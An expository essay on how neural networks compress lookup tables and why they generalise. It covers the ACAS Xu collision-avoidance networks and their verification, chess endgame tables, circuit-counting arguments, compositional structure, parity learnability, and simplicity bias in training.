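A network can agree with a table on 98 per cent of rows and still do much worse on the hard ones, because most rows are easy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the published networks with ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of rows where the advice was to do nothing, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of rows where it was to turn. If nine rows in ten were "do nothing" rows, a network that matched 98 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest would still score 94 per cent overall.

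These figures are much worse than the 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues measured for turns, and compression may not be the only reason. The tables in the newer comparison have about 450 million rows in total, compared with 120 million in the table used in the original work, so the networks may have been trained on partly different answers.

Boniol and colleagues also compressed the table without a network, using binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, in which identical branches are merged. Their diagrams reproduce the table's advisory in every row exactly and take 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each previous advisory, compared with the table's 944 MB. Much of that saving comes from dropping the scores, but a table of advisories alone would still need about 94 MB. The networks are smaller still, at about 0.5 MB,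 and do supply scores. But the diagrams achieve most of the compression with no training and no errors, because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advisory.

### From single answers to whole encounters

A wrong row doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since the system issues a new advisory every second and may recover. And a series of advisories that each look reasonable can still end badly. Simulations test whole encounters but can't rule out a rare failure. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed this out when they introduced *Reluplex*, a program that proves statements about a network from its internal arithmetic. They used it to check, for example, that the system will command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such proofs cover every input in a region, but only one output at a time. They also apply to the networks and not the tables, and Boniol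 and colleagues found that several properties proved for some networks are false in the tables.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked complete encounters by running them backwards. They made assumptions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method has four steps:

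1. Divide all near collisions, meaning positions within 500 feet at the same altitude, into small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the ones where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

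If every group runs out of earlier situations, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If any group reaches the starting distance, it gives a candidate collision. Bak and Tran replayed these candidates on the original networks without rounding.

They usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one, the intruder flew at about 760 miles per hour and the unmanned aircraft at 96. The networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late. This failure looks more like a limit of the system's range than a compression error. It is harder to excuse another case, in which a fast intruder was coming up from behind. The slower aircraft was already moving clear and would have missed the intruder without the safety system, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path, and the two passed within about 250 feet.

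Random testing rarely finds these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude under the same assumptions, they got about 17 collisions on average, nearly all between a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. With the altitudes converging, they got fewer than one per 15 million encounters. The backward search found collisions at far less extreme speeds. It also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe under these assumptions when the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Bak and Tran didn't run the same check on the table, so their results show that the networks are unsafe but not how much of the danger came from compression.

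### Keeping part of the table

One remedy is to keep the table rows that the network gets wrong. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They fixed both speeds to simplify the input space, divided it into 304,000 boxes, and tried to prove for each box that the network's advisories were consistent with the table's. Where the proof failed, the system stores the table's entries and uses them instead of the network.

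Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built hybrids for two simplified public systems and published the code. They ran the networks on every row and stored every row the networks got wrong as an exception. The networks were right on 99.65 per cent of rows in the system that advises turns, and on 97.77 per cent in the one that advises climbs and descents. In the second system, the exceptions are about 2 per cent of the rows but take up 99.4 per cent of the hybrid's 223 MiB (a MiB is about 1.05 MB). Each exception takes up about 280 bytes on average, because the hybrid also has to store its input and a search structure.

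Christensen and colleagues compare the hybrid's size with the 4,096 MiB needed for a full-scale system, which gives a large saving. But the simplified system is much smaller, with about 36 million rows. A plain list of its best advisories in a fixed order would take about 35 MiB at one byte per row, so the hybrid as built is over six times larger than that table. A tighter format would shrink the hybrid to an estimated 20 MiB. Being right on 98 per cent of rows saves little space if the other 2 per cent have no pattern that lets them be listed compactly.

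### Chess with and without a complete table

Chess endgame tables give the result of perfect play from every position with few pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set for seven pieces, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used such tables to evaluate the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its network learned by playing against itself, whereas the ACAS Xu networks were trained to copy a table.

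Haque and colleagues tested all the non-trivial endings with three and four pieces, about 20.7 million positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. An early version of the network, choosing moves without any search, made mistakes in 10 per cent of positions. A strong version made 47,586 mistakes, or 0.23 per cent. When the program also searched ahead, with 400 simulations per move, it made only 714.

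The mistakes were again concentrated in unusual positions. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4 per cent of the positions tested were draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 per cent of the draws and 0.15 per cent of the wins. It also tended to make more mistakes in positions where the number of moves to a forced mate was a rare one. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later extended the comparison to Stockfish, the other leading chess program.

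No table exists for a full board in chess, so a network has to learn from a sample of positions. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million human games. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict which of 128 equal ranges each estimate fell in. The estimates alone take up about 13 GB at seven bits each, while the largest network's 270 million parameters take up about 0.5 GB at 16 bits each.

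To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. It does no search outside the network, though a chess network may look ahead within its layers. The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so stored answers can't explain that score.

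In a tournament between programs, however, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish, with the same time limit it had used to produce the training data, scored 2711. Part of the weakness comes from the input, which describes the current board but not the earlier moves. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't tell when this is about to happen. Leela's network for judging positions, which has a different design and receives the game's history, did better without search, scoring 2418 in the same tournament. The Leela team published a transformer design of its own at about the same time.

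### Inputs between the rows

Julian and colleagues trained their networks on every row of the ACAS Xu table, but most inputs in flight are not in it, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and the table covers only a grid of values. The networks take 32-bit numbers, which allow more than 10^40 different inputs within the system's operating range. A full lookup table for the networks' behaviour would therefore be far larger than the 2 GB table they learned from, and checking the networks against that table does not directly test their outputs for inputs between the grid points.

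The original system uses the nearest row for situations that fall between grid points, so its advisories change in steps. The networks' scores change smoothly between grid points, and Julian and colleagues think this is why the networks sometimes beat the table. In one simulated encounter, the networks issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision that the table did not.

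A network's output can also change abruptly where it should be smooth. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before impact, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing in the network's design makes it treat them alike. Christensen and colleagues avoid unexpected outputs between grid points by rounding every input to the nearest row before running their hybrid. Its output then always matches some row of the table, but rounding removes the smoothing that may have helped the original networks.

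## Why can some functions be stored in far less space than their tables?

Almost no function has a description much shorter than its table. The table for a yes-or-no function of n bits has 2^n rows with one bit in each. Every way of filling it in gives a different function, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, which is 256 for three bits and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. Descriptions of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B functions. A code ten bits shorter than the table can therefore describe at most one function in 1,024, and a code half as long as the table can describe practically none. This limit applies to every kind of code, including a network's parameters.

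Llama 3 8B's parameters take up 128 billion bits, so they have 2^(128 billion) possible settings. A yes-or-no function of 37 bits, slightly more than two tokens, has a table of 137 billion rows, so there are 2^(137 billion) such functions. Even for inputs this short, then, the network can compute at most one function in 2^(9 billion), whatever its parameters. If a network of this size does well at a task with much longer inputs, the task must be very unusual among all possible tasks.

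### Most functions need enormous circuits

Describing a function with a circuit instead of a table does not get around this limit for most functions. Shannon showed this for electrical circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). In the modern version of his result, a circuit consists of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT, and most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates. For 100 bits, that is about 10^28 gates.

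The proof, which Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, set out in half a page, also works by counting. To specify a gate, we choose one of three operations and say where its two inputs come from, which can be any of the S gates, the n input bits, or the constants 0 and 1. Since the numbering of the gates doesn't matter, there are fewer than (6e²S)^(S+1) different circuits of up to S gates. To cover even a modest share of the 2^(2^n) functions, S has to satisfy roughly

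(S + 1)(5.5 + log₂ S) ≥ 2^n

which gives S ≈ 2^n/n. The mathematician Oleg Lupanov later showed that this many gates are also enough for every function. According to *Separating Circuits* (2021), the two limits differ from 2^n/n only by a fraction of order (log n)/n. The factor of n isn't a real saving, because it takes about n bits to write down how each gate is connected, so the description of the circuit is about as long as the table.

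*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) explains that Shannon's argument also covers circuits that only approximate a function. This matters because a language model doesn't have to be right every time. For a typical function of 100 bits, a circuit that is right on just 51 per cent of the rows still needs more than 10^24 gates.

### What makes a function exceptional

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, asked which properties of real tasks mean they are not subject to this limit. Their example is a network that tells cats from dogs in million-pixel greyscale photographs, with 256 possible values per pixel. There are 256^1,000,000 such images, or about 10^2,400,000, and storing an arbitrary function would require a separate probability for each.

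With n inputs that can each take v values, the table has v^n rows. But if each pixel independently counts for or against "cat", the network only needs to store one number for each of a pixel's 256 possible values, then add up the numbers for the values in the image. That takes v × n numbers, or 256 million for a million-pixel image. Lin and colleagues call this a "combinatorial swindle" because it replaces exponentiation with multiplication.

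A single pixel is very weak evidence of whether an image shows a cat, so a useful classifier also has to consider combinations of pixels. A table for one pair of pixels has 65,536 entries. An image has about 2 million pairs of adjacent pixels, so a separate table for each pair would take about 131 billion numbers in total. If the same two tables, one for horizontal pairs and one for vertical pairs, work everywhere in the image, the total falls to 131,072.

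Lin and colleagues describe these savings with a polynomial. Let H(x) be the negative logarithm of the probability of data x, given what produced it. Then

H(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

where each h is an adjustable number. If the inputs are bits, the full series has 2^n terms, as many as the table has rows, so writing a function this way saves nothing by itself. Savings come from leaving terms out. For a row of 100 atoms whose magnetism points either up or down, the numbers are as follows:

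| Assumption added | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Low order: atoms interact at most in pairs | 5,051 |
| Locality: only neighbours interact | 200 |
| Symmetry: the same rule applies all along the row | 3 |

Physics often justifies such assumptions. Lin and colleagues point out that the polynomials in fundamental physics usually have an order from two to four, and that the standard model of particle physics has order four and only 32 parameters. They admit that even a simple system can look very complicated to an observer who sees only some of its variables.

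The remaining property is composition: a process builds up the data in simple steps. For the Planck satellite, about ten cosmological numbers determine about 10^4 numbers that describe how matter clumped in the early universe. These determine a pattern of background radiation described by 10^8 numbers. That pattern becomes a set of sky maps with 10^9 numbers, and the maps become 10^12 satellite measurements. Each step has a short description, so the whole process does too.

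A network that interprets the data has to run this process backwards. Lin and colleagues prove that it can do so one step at a time and keep all the information that the measurements still contain about the original numbers. But the proof doesn't show that each backward step is compact. Encryption is a short process that nobody can feasibly reverse without the key, so data produced by a simple process may not be simple to interpret. For natural data, Lin and colleagues say only that efficient backward steps are plausible.

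### Multiplication with four neurons

A polynomial is useful here only if a network can calculate it cheaply. A neuron in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ. It has no built-in way to multiply two inputs together. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons can do this for almost any smooth curve, using the identity (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Close to zero, a smooth curve looks like σ₀ + σ₁u + σ₂u²/2, so the combination

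[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂

cancels everything except uv and some much smaller terms. If σ is the exponential function, for instance, 0.2 × 0.3 comes out as 0.0613. Shrinking both inputs tenfold and multiplying the result by 100 gives 0.06001. The error can be made as small as we like in this way without adding neurons.

A network can multiply 32 numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications of four neurons each, or 124 neurons in five layers. A network with a single hidden layer, where no hidden neuron can use another's result, needs 2^32 neurons, or about 4.3 billion.

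The proof starts from a network with m hidden neurons that multiplies n numbers to any desired accuracy. For each of the 2^n subsets of the inputs, the proof forms a row with one entry per neuron, which is the product of that neuron's weights on the inputs in the subset. If some combination of these rows cancelled out, the equations that make the network multiply correctly would force a combination of different products, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, to cancel for all values of the inputs. That is impossible, so the 2^n rows are independent. Since there can't be more independent rows than columns, and there are m columns, m is at least 2^n.

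This result applies to networks with one hidden layer and continuous inputs, so it doesn't show that two or three layers would be too few. If the inputs are bits, a single neuron can compute their product, because the product of n bits is 1 only when their sum is n.

### Data built in levels

Language seems to have the kind of composition that makes depth useful, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. Theorists study this with an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model. It starts with one symbol, the label, and replaces it with a short string chosen at random from the symbol's allowed replacements. It then does the same to each new symbol, for a fixed number of levels. The network receives only the final string and has to predict the label.

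Suppose a grammar has 32 symbols at each level, and each symbol can be replaced by any of eight pairs. After five levels of replacement, the string is 32 symbols long. If no two symbols share a replacement, there are about 3 × 10^29 possible strings, so a table of their labels would need that many rows, while the grammar has only 1,280 rules.

The number of examples a network needs also depends on its depth. With m replacements per symbol, s symbols in each replacement and L levels, earlier work conjectured that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). In the example, that is 33,000 compared with 8 × 10^28, so the shallow network would have to see a large share of all the strings the grammar can produce. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves the claim about deep networks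 for a network that has one layer per level and learns from the bottom up. Pairs that come from the same symbol give the same evidence about the label, so the first layer can learn to treat them alike, and the next layer then works with a string half as long. The proof relies on the network's layout already matching the grammar, and the claim about shallow networks is still a conjecture.

In real language, phrases vary in length. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) uses rules that replace one symbol with two or three, so the network isn't given the phrase boundaries in advance. It argues, with supporting experiments, that deep networks find the rules from correlations between the label and small groups of symbols.

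Two results suggest that these grammars resemble real data. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) used them to predict a sudden change in how image and text generators build up their output, and found that change with both images and text. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) built a next-token predictor that repeatedly merges neighbouring positions, mostly by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry. They trained it on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. For sequences of up to about eight tokens, it predicted as well as the best language models they tested, although the full table of probabilities would have 8,192^8 entries, about 2 × 10^31. With longer contexts, it fell behind deep transformers. Das and colleagues think imperfect training may be the cause, but it could also be that merging neighbours in a fixed tree misses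 some long-range structure in language.

### Parity: compact but hard to learn

A compact function can still be hard to learn, and parity is the standard example. Parity is 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its table has 2^n rows, and flipping any input bit changes the output. Yet a program can compute parity by reading the bits in order and keeping one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1. The equivalent circuit is a chain of n − 1 two-bit parity gates, each built from a few AND, OR and NOT gates. No circuit can be much smaller, because a circuit that ignores even one bit is right on exactly half of the inputs.

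Parity has some of the properties that Lin and colleagues list. It is symmetric, since the order of the bits doesn't matter, and it is a composition of small steps. But it isn't low-order, because as a polynomial in the bits it contains every possible term except the constant. The size of a shallow version depends on the components it uses. For n bits, a layer of AND gates feeding one OR gate needs 2^(n−1) ANDs, one for each string with an odd number of 1s. A single layer of n neurons is enough, because a neuron can check whether the number of 1s has passed a threshold.

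Now suppose a network has to learn the parity of a secret subset of 100 bits from examples. Gradient descent trains the network by making small shifts in its parameters, which works only if a small shift improves the predictions. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and the parities of any two agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A small shift changes the network's output by an amount that depends on the input, and the squared correlations between this change and all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1. Its correlation with a typical secret parity is therefore no more than about 2^−50, or 10^−15. Distinguishing such a small correlation from chance takes about 2^100 examples, so in practice training provides no usable signal about which way to shift the parameters.

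Majority, the function that answers yes if more than half the bits are 1, is much easier to learn. With 101 bits, each bit agrees with the answer about 54 per cent of the time, so gradient descent can make progress on every weight from the start. Ren and colleagues include a similar condition among those that make their method work. The output has to correlate with its lower-level parts, because otherwise the early layers have nothing to learn from. They also note that learning is easier when training supplies the intermediate results. For parity, these would be the running answers after each bit, so each step would involve only two bits.

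Parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every method. Each example gives an equation for whether the bits in the secret subset add up to an odd or even number, and slightly more than 100 equations are usually enough to find the subset with school algebra.

Lin and colleagues separate three questions: whether a network can express a function at all, how large it has to be, and whether training can find the right parameters. A big enough network can express any function of n bits, but a random table needs a large one. A secret parity helps to keep the questions apart because a small network can express it, yet training fails to find the right parameters.

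### Do physical laws explain success with images?

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that simple physical laws explain why networks can classify photographs. They argue that the functions networks compute may be quite complicated, and that Lin and colleagues would need to say more about how low-order polynomials in physics relate to recognising a dog. They think the explanation lies in the statistics of images.

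One example comes from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park. The range of contrasts had the same distribution whether they measured single pixels or averages over blocks of up to 32 × 32, so the statistics look the same after zooming out. Even reducing the images to pure black and white barely altered the pattern. Ruderman explained this similarity across scales with a model in which someone drops cardboard shapes of various sizes, each painted a single shade of grey, at random places on a plane. Pixels on the same object are alike, and objects come in all apparent sizes.

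Correlations between pairs of pixels can help find the edges of objects, but they don't separate cats from dogs. Batterman and Woodward therefore propose that networks learn correlations among three or more pixels. They found that counting how often three pixels at fixed distances are all white distinguishes handwritten digits better than counting pairs does.

The criticism is partly right. No one has derived the appearance of a dog from the standard model, and Lin and colleagues warn that partial observation can make a simple polynomial complicated. But an account based on correlations faces the counting problem too, because a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels has 80 million groups of three pixels and about 2 × 10^22 groups of ten. A network can't store a number for each group, so we still need to explain why a small set of them is enough. Locality, symmetry and composition are still the best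 candidates, and the photographs seem to show the first two, since nearby pixels tend to be alike and the statistics stay the same at different scales. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) adds that image generators which work on small patches have done well in practice. The properties that Lin and colleagues identified therefore probably matter for images, even if their link to fundamental physics is loose.

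### Could language be too big to fit?

Some critics have argued that human language doesn't fit in a network of feasible size. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments into five types: that human-level language can't be computed, takes too much computation, can't be learned from the available data, exceeds what language models can represent, or isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy puts the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" in the fourth group, because he reads it as an analogy with n-gram models. In the same group he puts one reading of Gary Marcus's claim that these models can't reason with symbols, and Noam Chomsky's prediction that they would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to".

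Guerzhoy notes that an n-gram model with a fixed n can't add two arbitrary whole numbers. Neither can any model with a finite context window, since the numbers may not fit in it. For numbers that do fit, an n-gram model with a large enough n could store every answer, but only as a full table, which would be impossibly large. The obstacle is therefore size, and the analogy with language models holds only if they also lack a compact way to add. A similar problem affects arguments based on Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 results on perceptrons, an early type of neural network. A single-layer perceptron can't compute even the parity of two bits, but a network with one hidden layer can.

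General results about computation also give reason to think that language can fit in a compact network. Beame and Sabharwal cite a theorem that a program which runs for T steps has an equivalent circuit of at most about T log T gates. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, replaces each gate with a small piece of network, so any function a computer can calculate efficiently has a reasonably compact network at a given precision. Language would therefore fit if an efficient program could produce it. People produce language in seconds with a brain of limited size, so such a program probably exists unless the brain does something no computer could imitate.

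The theorem doesn't show whether 8 billion parameters are enough, because much larger networks also count as "efficient". It also applies to too many functions to explain why training succeeds. *Position* (2025) calls a function compositionally sparse if it is made of a moderate number of steps that each depend on only a few variables, and reports that all efficiently computable functions, which include parity and encryption, have this property.

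The evidence on actual size comes from trained models, which have already proved one prediction wrong. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported in 2020 that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums. Guerzhoy classes Bender and Koller's argument as one about learning, though he suspects that they pictured the model as something like an n-gram.

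He finds that many sceptical arguments, when stated precisely, are about learning. Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof that no feasible training could produce human-level AI. Guerzhoy replies that their argument shows only that some efficiently generated data is unlearnable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard. Gradient descent is already known to fail on some compact functions, such as secret parities. To rule out language in the same way, a proof would have to show that language gives training as little usable information as secret parities do.

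## Why does training find functions of this kind?

A network's design does not force training to find a function that generalises, meaning one that works on inputs outside the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave every training image a random label, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new images, because random labels contain no pattern that carries over.

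A list of random labels for the 50,000 training images takes about 166,000 bits. The largest of these networks had 1.7 million parameters, so it had ample room to store them. Learning the random labels took only a few times longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels.

Why does the same network find a useful function when the labels are true? There are 10^10,000 ways to label CIFAR10's 10,000 test images. In principle, a network could label every training image correctly and still label the test images in almost any of these ways, nearly all of which would make it useless.

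The traditional answer was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks the weights a little at each training step, and random cropping trains the network on shifted copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues switched these off. The table gives accuracy on new images for networks that all got at least 99.8 per cent of their training images right.

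| Network | True labels, regularised | True labels, not regularised | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 89.1% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Three plain layers of 512 neurons | 53.4% (weight decay only) | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Switching off regularisation lowered accuracy by between one and five percentage points. Accuracy varied by 33 points across the three networks, although they have about the same number of parameters. Regularisation therefore helps, but most of the explanation must be something else, and the design of the network is an obvious candidate.

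### Random weights give simple tables

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network so small that they could write out its whole lookup table. The network takes seven bits as input, has two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and outputs one bit. Its table has 128 rows, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible tables, and the network can produce almost all of them.

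They set the weights at random, recorded the resulting table, and repeated this up to ten billion times without any training. Some tables came up again and again, whereas if all tables were equally likely, almost certainly none would have repeated. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common table has probability 1/(89r), so the most common one appears about once in 89 tries. If the rule holds for all the tables, the most likely table is about 10^39 times as probable as the least likely.

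The common tables were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which treats the 128 outputs as a string and counts the distinct patterns in it, much as a zip program does. A table of all zeros or of alternating zeros and ones scores low, and a typical random table scores high. The probabilities stayed under a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is its measured complexity. Each network has its own values of a and b, which are the same for every function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

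The limit comes from a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string or function f. Someone who knows the network's design and how we pick the weights can work out the probability P(f) of each table f. We can therefore describe tables to them using a code that gives more probable tables shorter code words, so that f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Describing the setup takes another c bits, so K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). A function with high probability therefore has to be simple.

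However, this argument would hold even if all tables were equally likely, so it shows which direction any bias must take but not that there is one. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proved that a bias exists in the simplest case, a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is positive. It showed that the number of 1s in the neuron's table is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1.

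The proof fixes the sizes of the weights first and then chooses their signs. With two weights of sizes 3 and 1, for example, the four choices of sign give tables with three, two, one and no 1s. In general, with n weights, each of the 2^n choices of sign is equally likely and gives a different number of 1s. For seven bits, each possible number of 1s therefore has a probability of 1/128. Only one table has no 1s, so it gets the full 1/128, while seven tables with a single 1 share the same probability, and far more tables share it for numbers in the middle. A table that is mostly 0s or mostly 1s, which has a short description, is thus much more likely than one with a more even mix. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that adding layers strengthens this bias in very wide networks.

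### What happens when the bias is weaker

These results concern untrained networks. To show that simplicity bias explains generalisation, researchers had to change the bias and see whether generalisation changed with it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) changes the bias by using larger starting weights in networks whose neurons use a curve called tanh. The larger weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs get unrelated outputs. This pushes the network towards complex functions without changing which functions it can express.

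They trained ten-layer networks of this type on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit any such training set. When the correct table was simple, networks with ordinary starting weights did much better than networks with weights eight times as large. The difference shrank as the correct table became more complex, and on very complex tables both did badly. A program that picked at random among the tables that fit did no better than chance.

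Mingard and colleagues explain the results with Bayes' rule:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the prior, the probability that random weights give the function f before training. P(S|f) is the likelihood, which is 1 if f gives the right answer on every example in the training set S and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, and P(f|S) is the probability of f among the networks that do. The data therefore eliminate the functions that make mistakes on S, and the remaining functions keep their relative prior probabilities. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the rows fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on 10 per cent of rows has roughly one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples.

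The prior depends on the network and the likelihood on the data, so Mingard and colleagues could calculate the two separately and multiply them. They used the product to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find, and compared the prediction with a thousand trained networks for each of three target tables. The prediction matched the main trends for both sizes of starting weights. Gradient descent therefore seems to find functions in roughly the proportions in which random weights produce them.

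The strength of the bias matters a great deal because there are so many complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. With ordinary starting weights, it also roughly halves the probability of each one, so the two effects cancel and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With the larger weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this didn't offset the number of complex functions. If each extra bit divided a function's probability by 2^0.9 instead of 2, functions that are 100 bits more complex would be about a thousand times more likely as a group.

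This also explains why a large capacity does so little harm. In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The program that picked at random made steadily more errors as this limit rose past the complexity of the correct table. Raising the limit made little difference to the network with ordinary weights, because it rarely produced the complex functions even when they were allowed.

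### From 128 rows to real networks

The small network's table has 128 rows, but a large network's can have 10^41,845. Nobody can sample a table that size in full, so tests on larger networks look at a small part of it. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR10 images, set the weights of an image network at random many times, and recorded how it labelled them. The more probable labellings were again simpler. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and on handwritten digits, and found that larger starting weights led to more errors on new images. They couldn't calculate the likelihood for these networks, so the evidence here is that the results resemble those from the small case.

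In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generate sequences of ten binary symbols. Sequences that repeat a short pattern came up far more often than irregular ones. They also measured the probabilities that trained GPT-3 models gave to number sequences produced by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the largest model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller ones did.

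These experiments measure the simplicity of a model's output, not that of the function that produces it. A model that tends to repeat its last few tokens would pass the GPT-2 test, however complex the rest of its lookup table was. So the evidence for simplicity bias is good in small networks and suggestive in large ones, but no one has measured the bias for the complete function of a language model.

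### Is gradient descent needed?

On the Bayesian account, the training method should matter very little. If good functions take up most of the volume of parameter space that fits the data, any method of finding a fit should work. This is called the volume hypothesis. The theorem above implies that a function with a large volume also has a short description. The rival view is that gradient descent itself is biased towards good solutions.

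A simple equation shows how training could find functions of this kind. Suppose training has to find two weights that add up to 2. Infinitely many pairs will do, including 2 and 0, or 100 and −98. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes both weights equally at every step and arrives at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent does the same in any linear model. Real networks are not linear, but their training follows a similar pattern. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which a simple linear rule could account for most of a network's predictions early in training, and more complex functions appeared later.

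The most direct test replaces gradient descent with guessing. A program sets all the weights at random, over and over, until the network fits the training data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this and found that the networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent. But guessing is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes indirectly for larger training sets and concluded instead that typical solutions were often as good as those found by carefully tuned training.

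Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that both were right, depending on the amount of data. They used networks with at least 76,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and a method from physics for counting rare states. The method flips a few weights at a time and penalizes returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The size of each combination's penalty shows how many weight settings produce that combination. The longest run took 645 hours. "Typical fit" below is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that get every training image right. The results for their basic network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), were as follows:

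| Training images | Digits, typical fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

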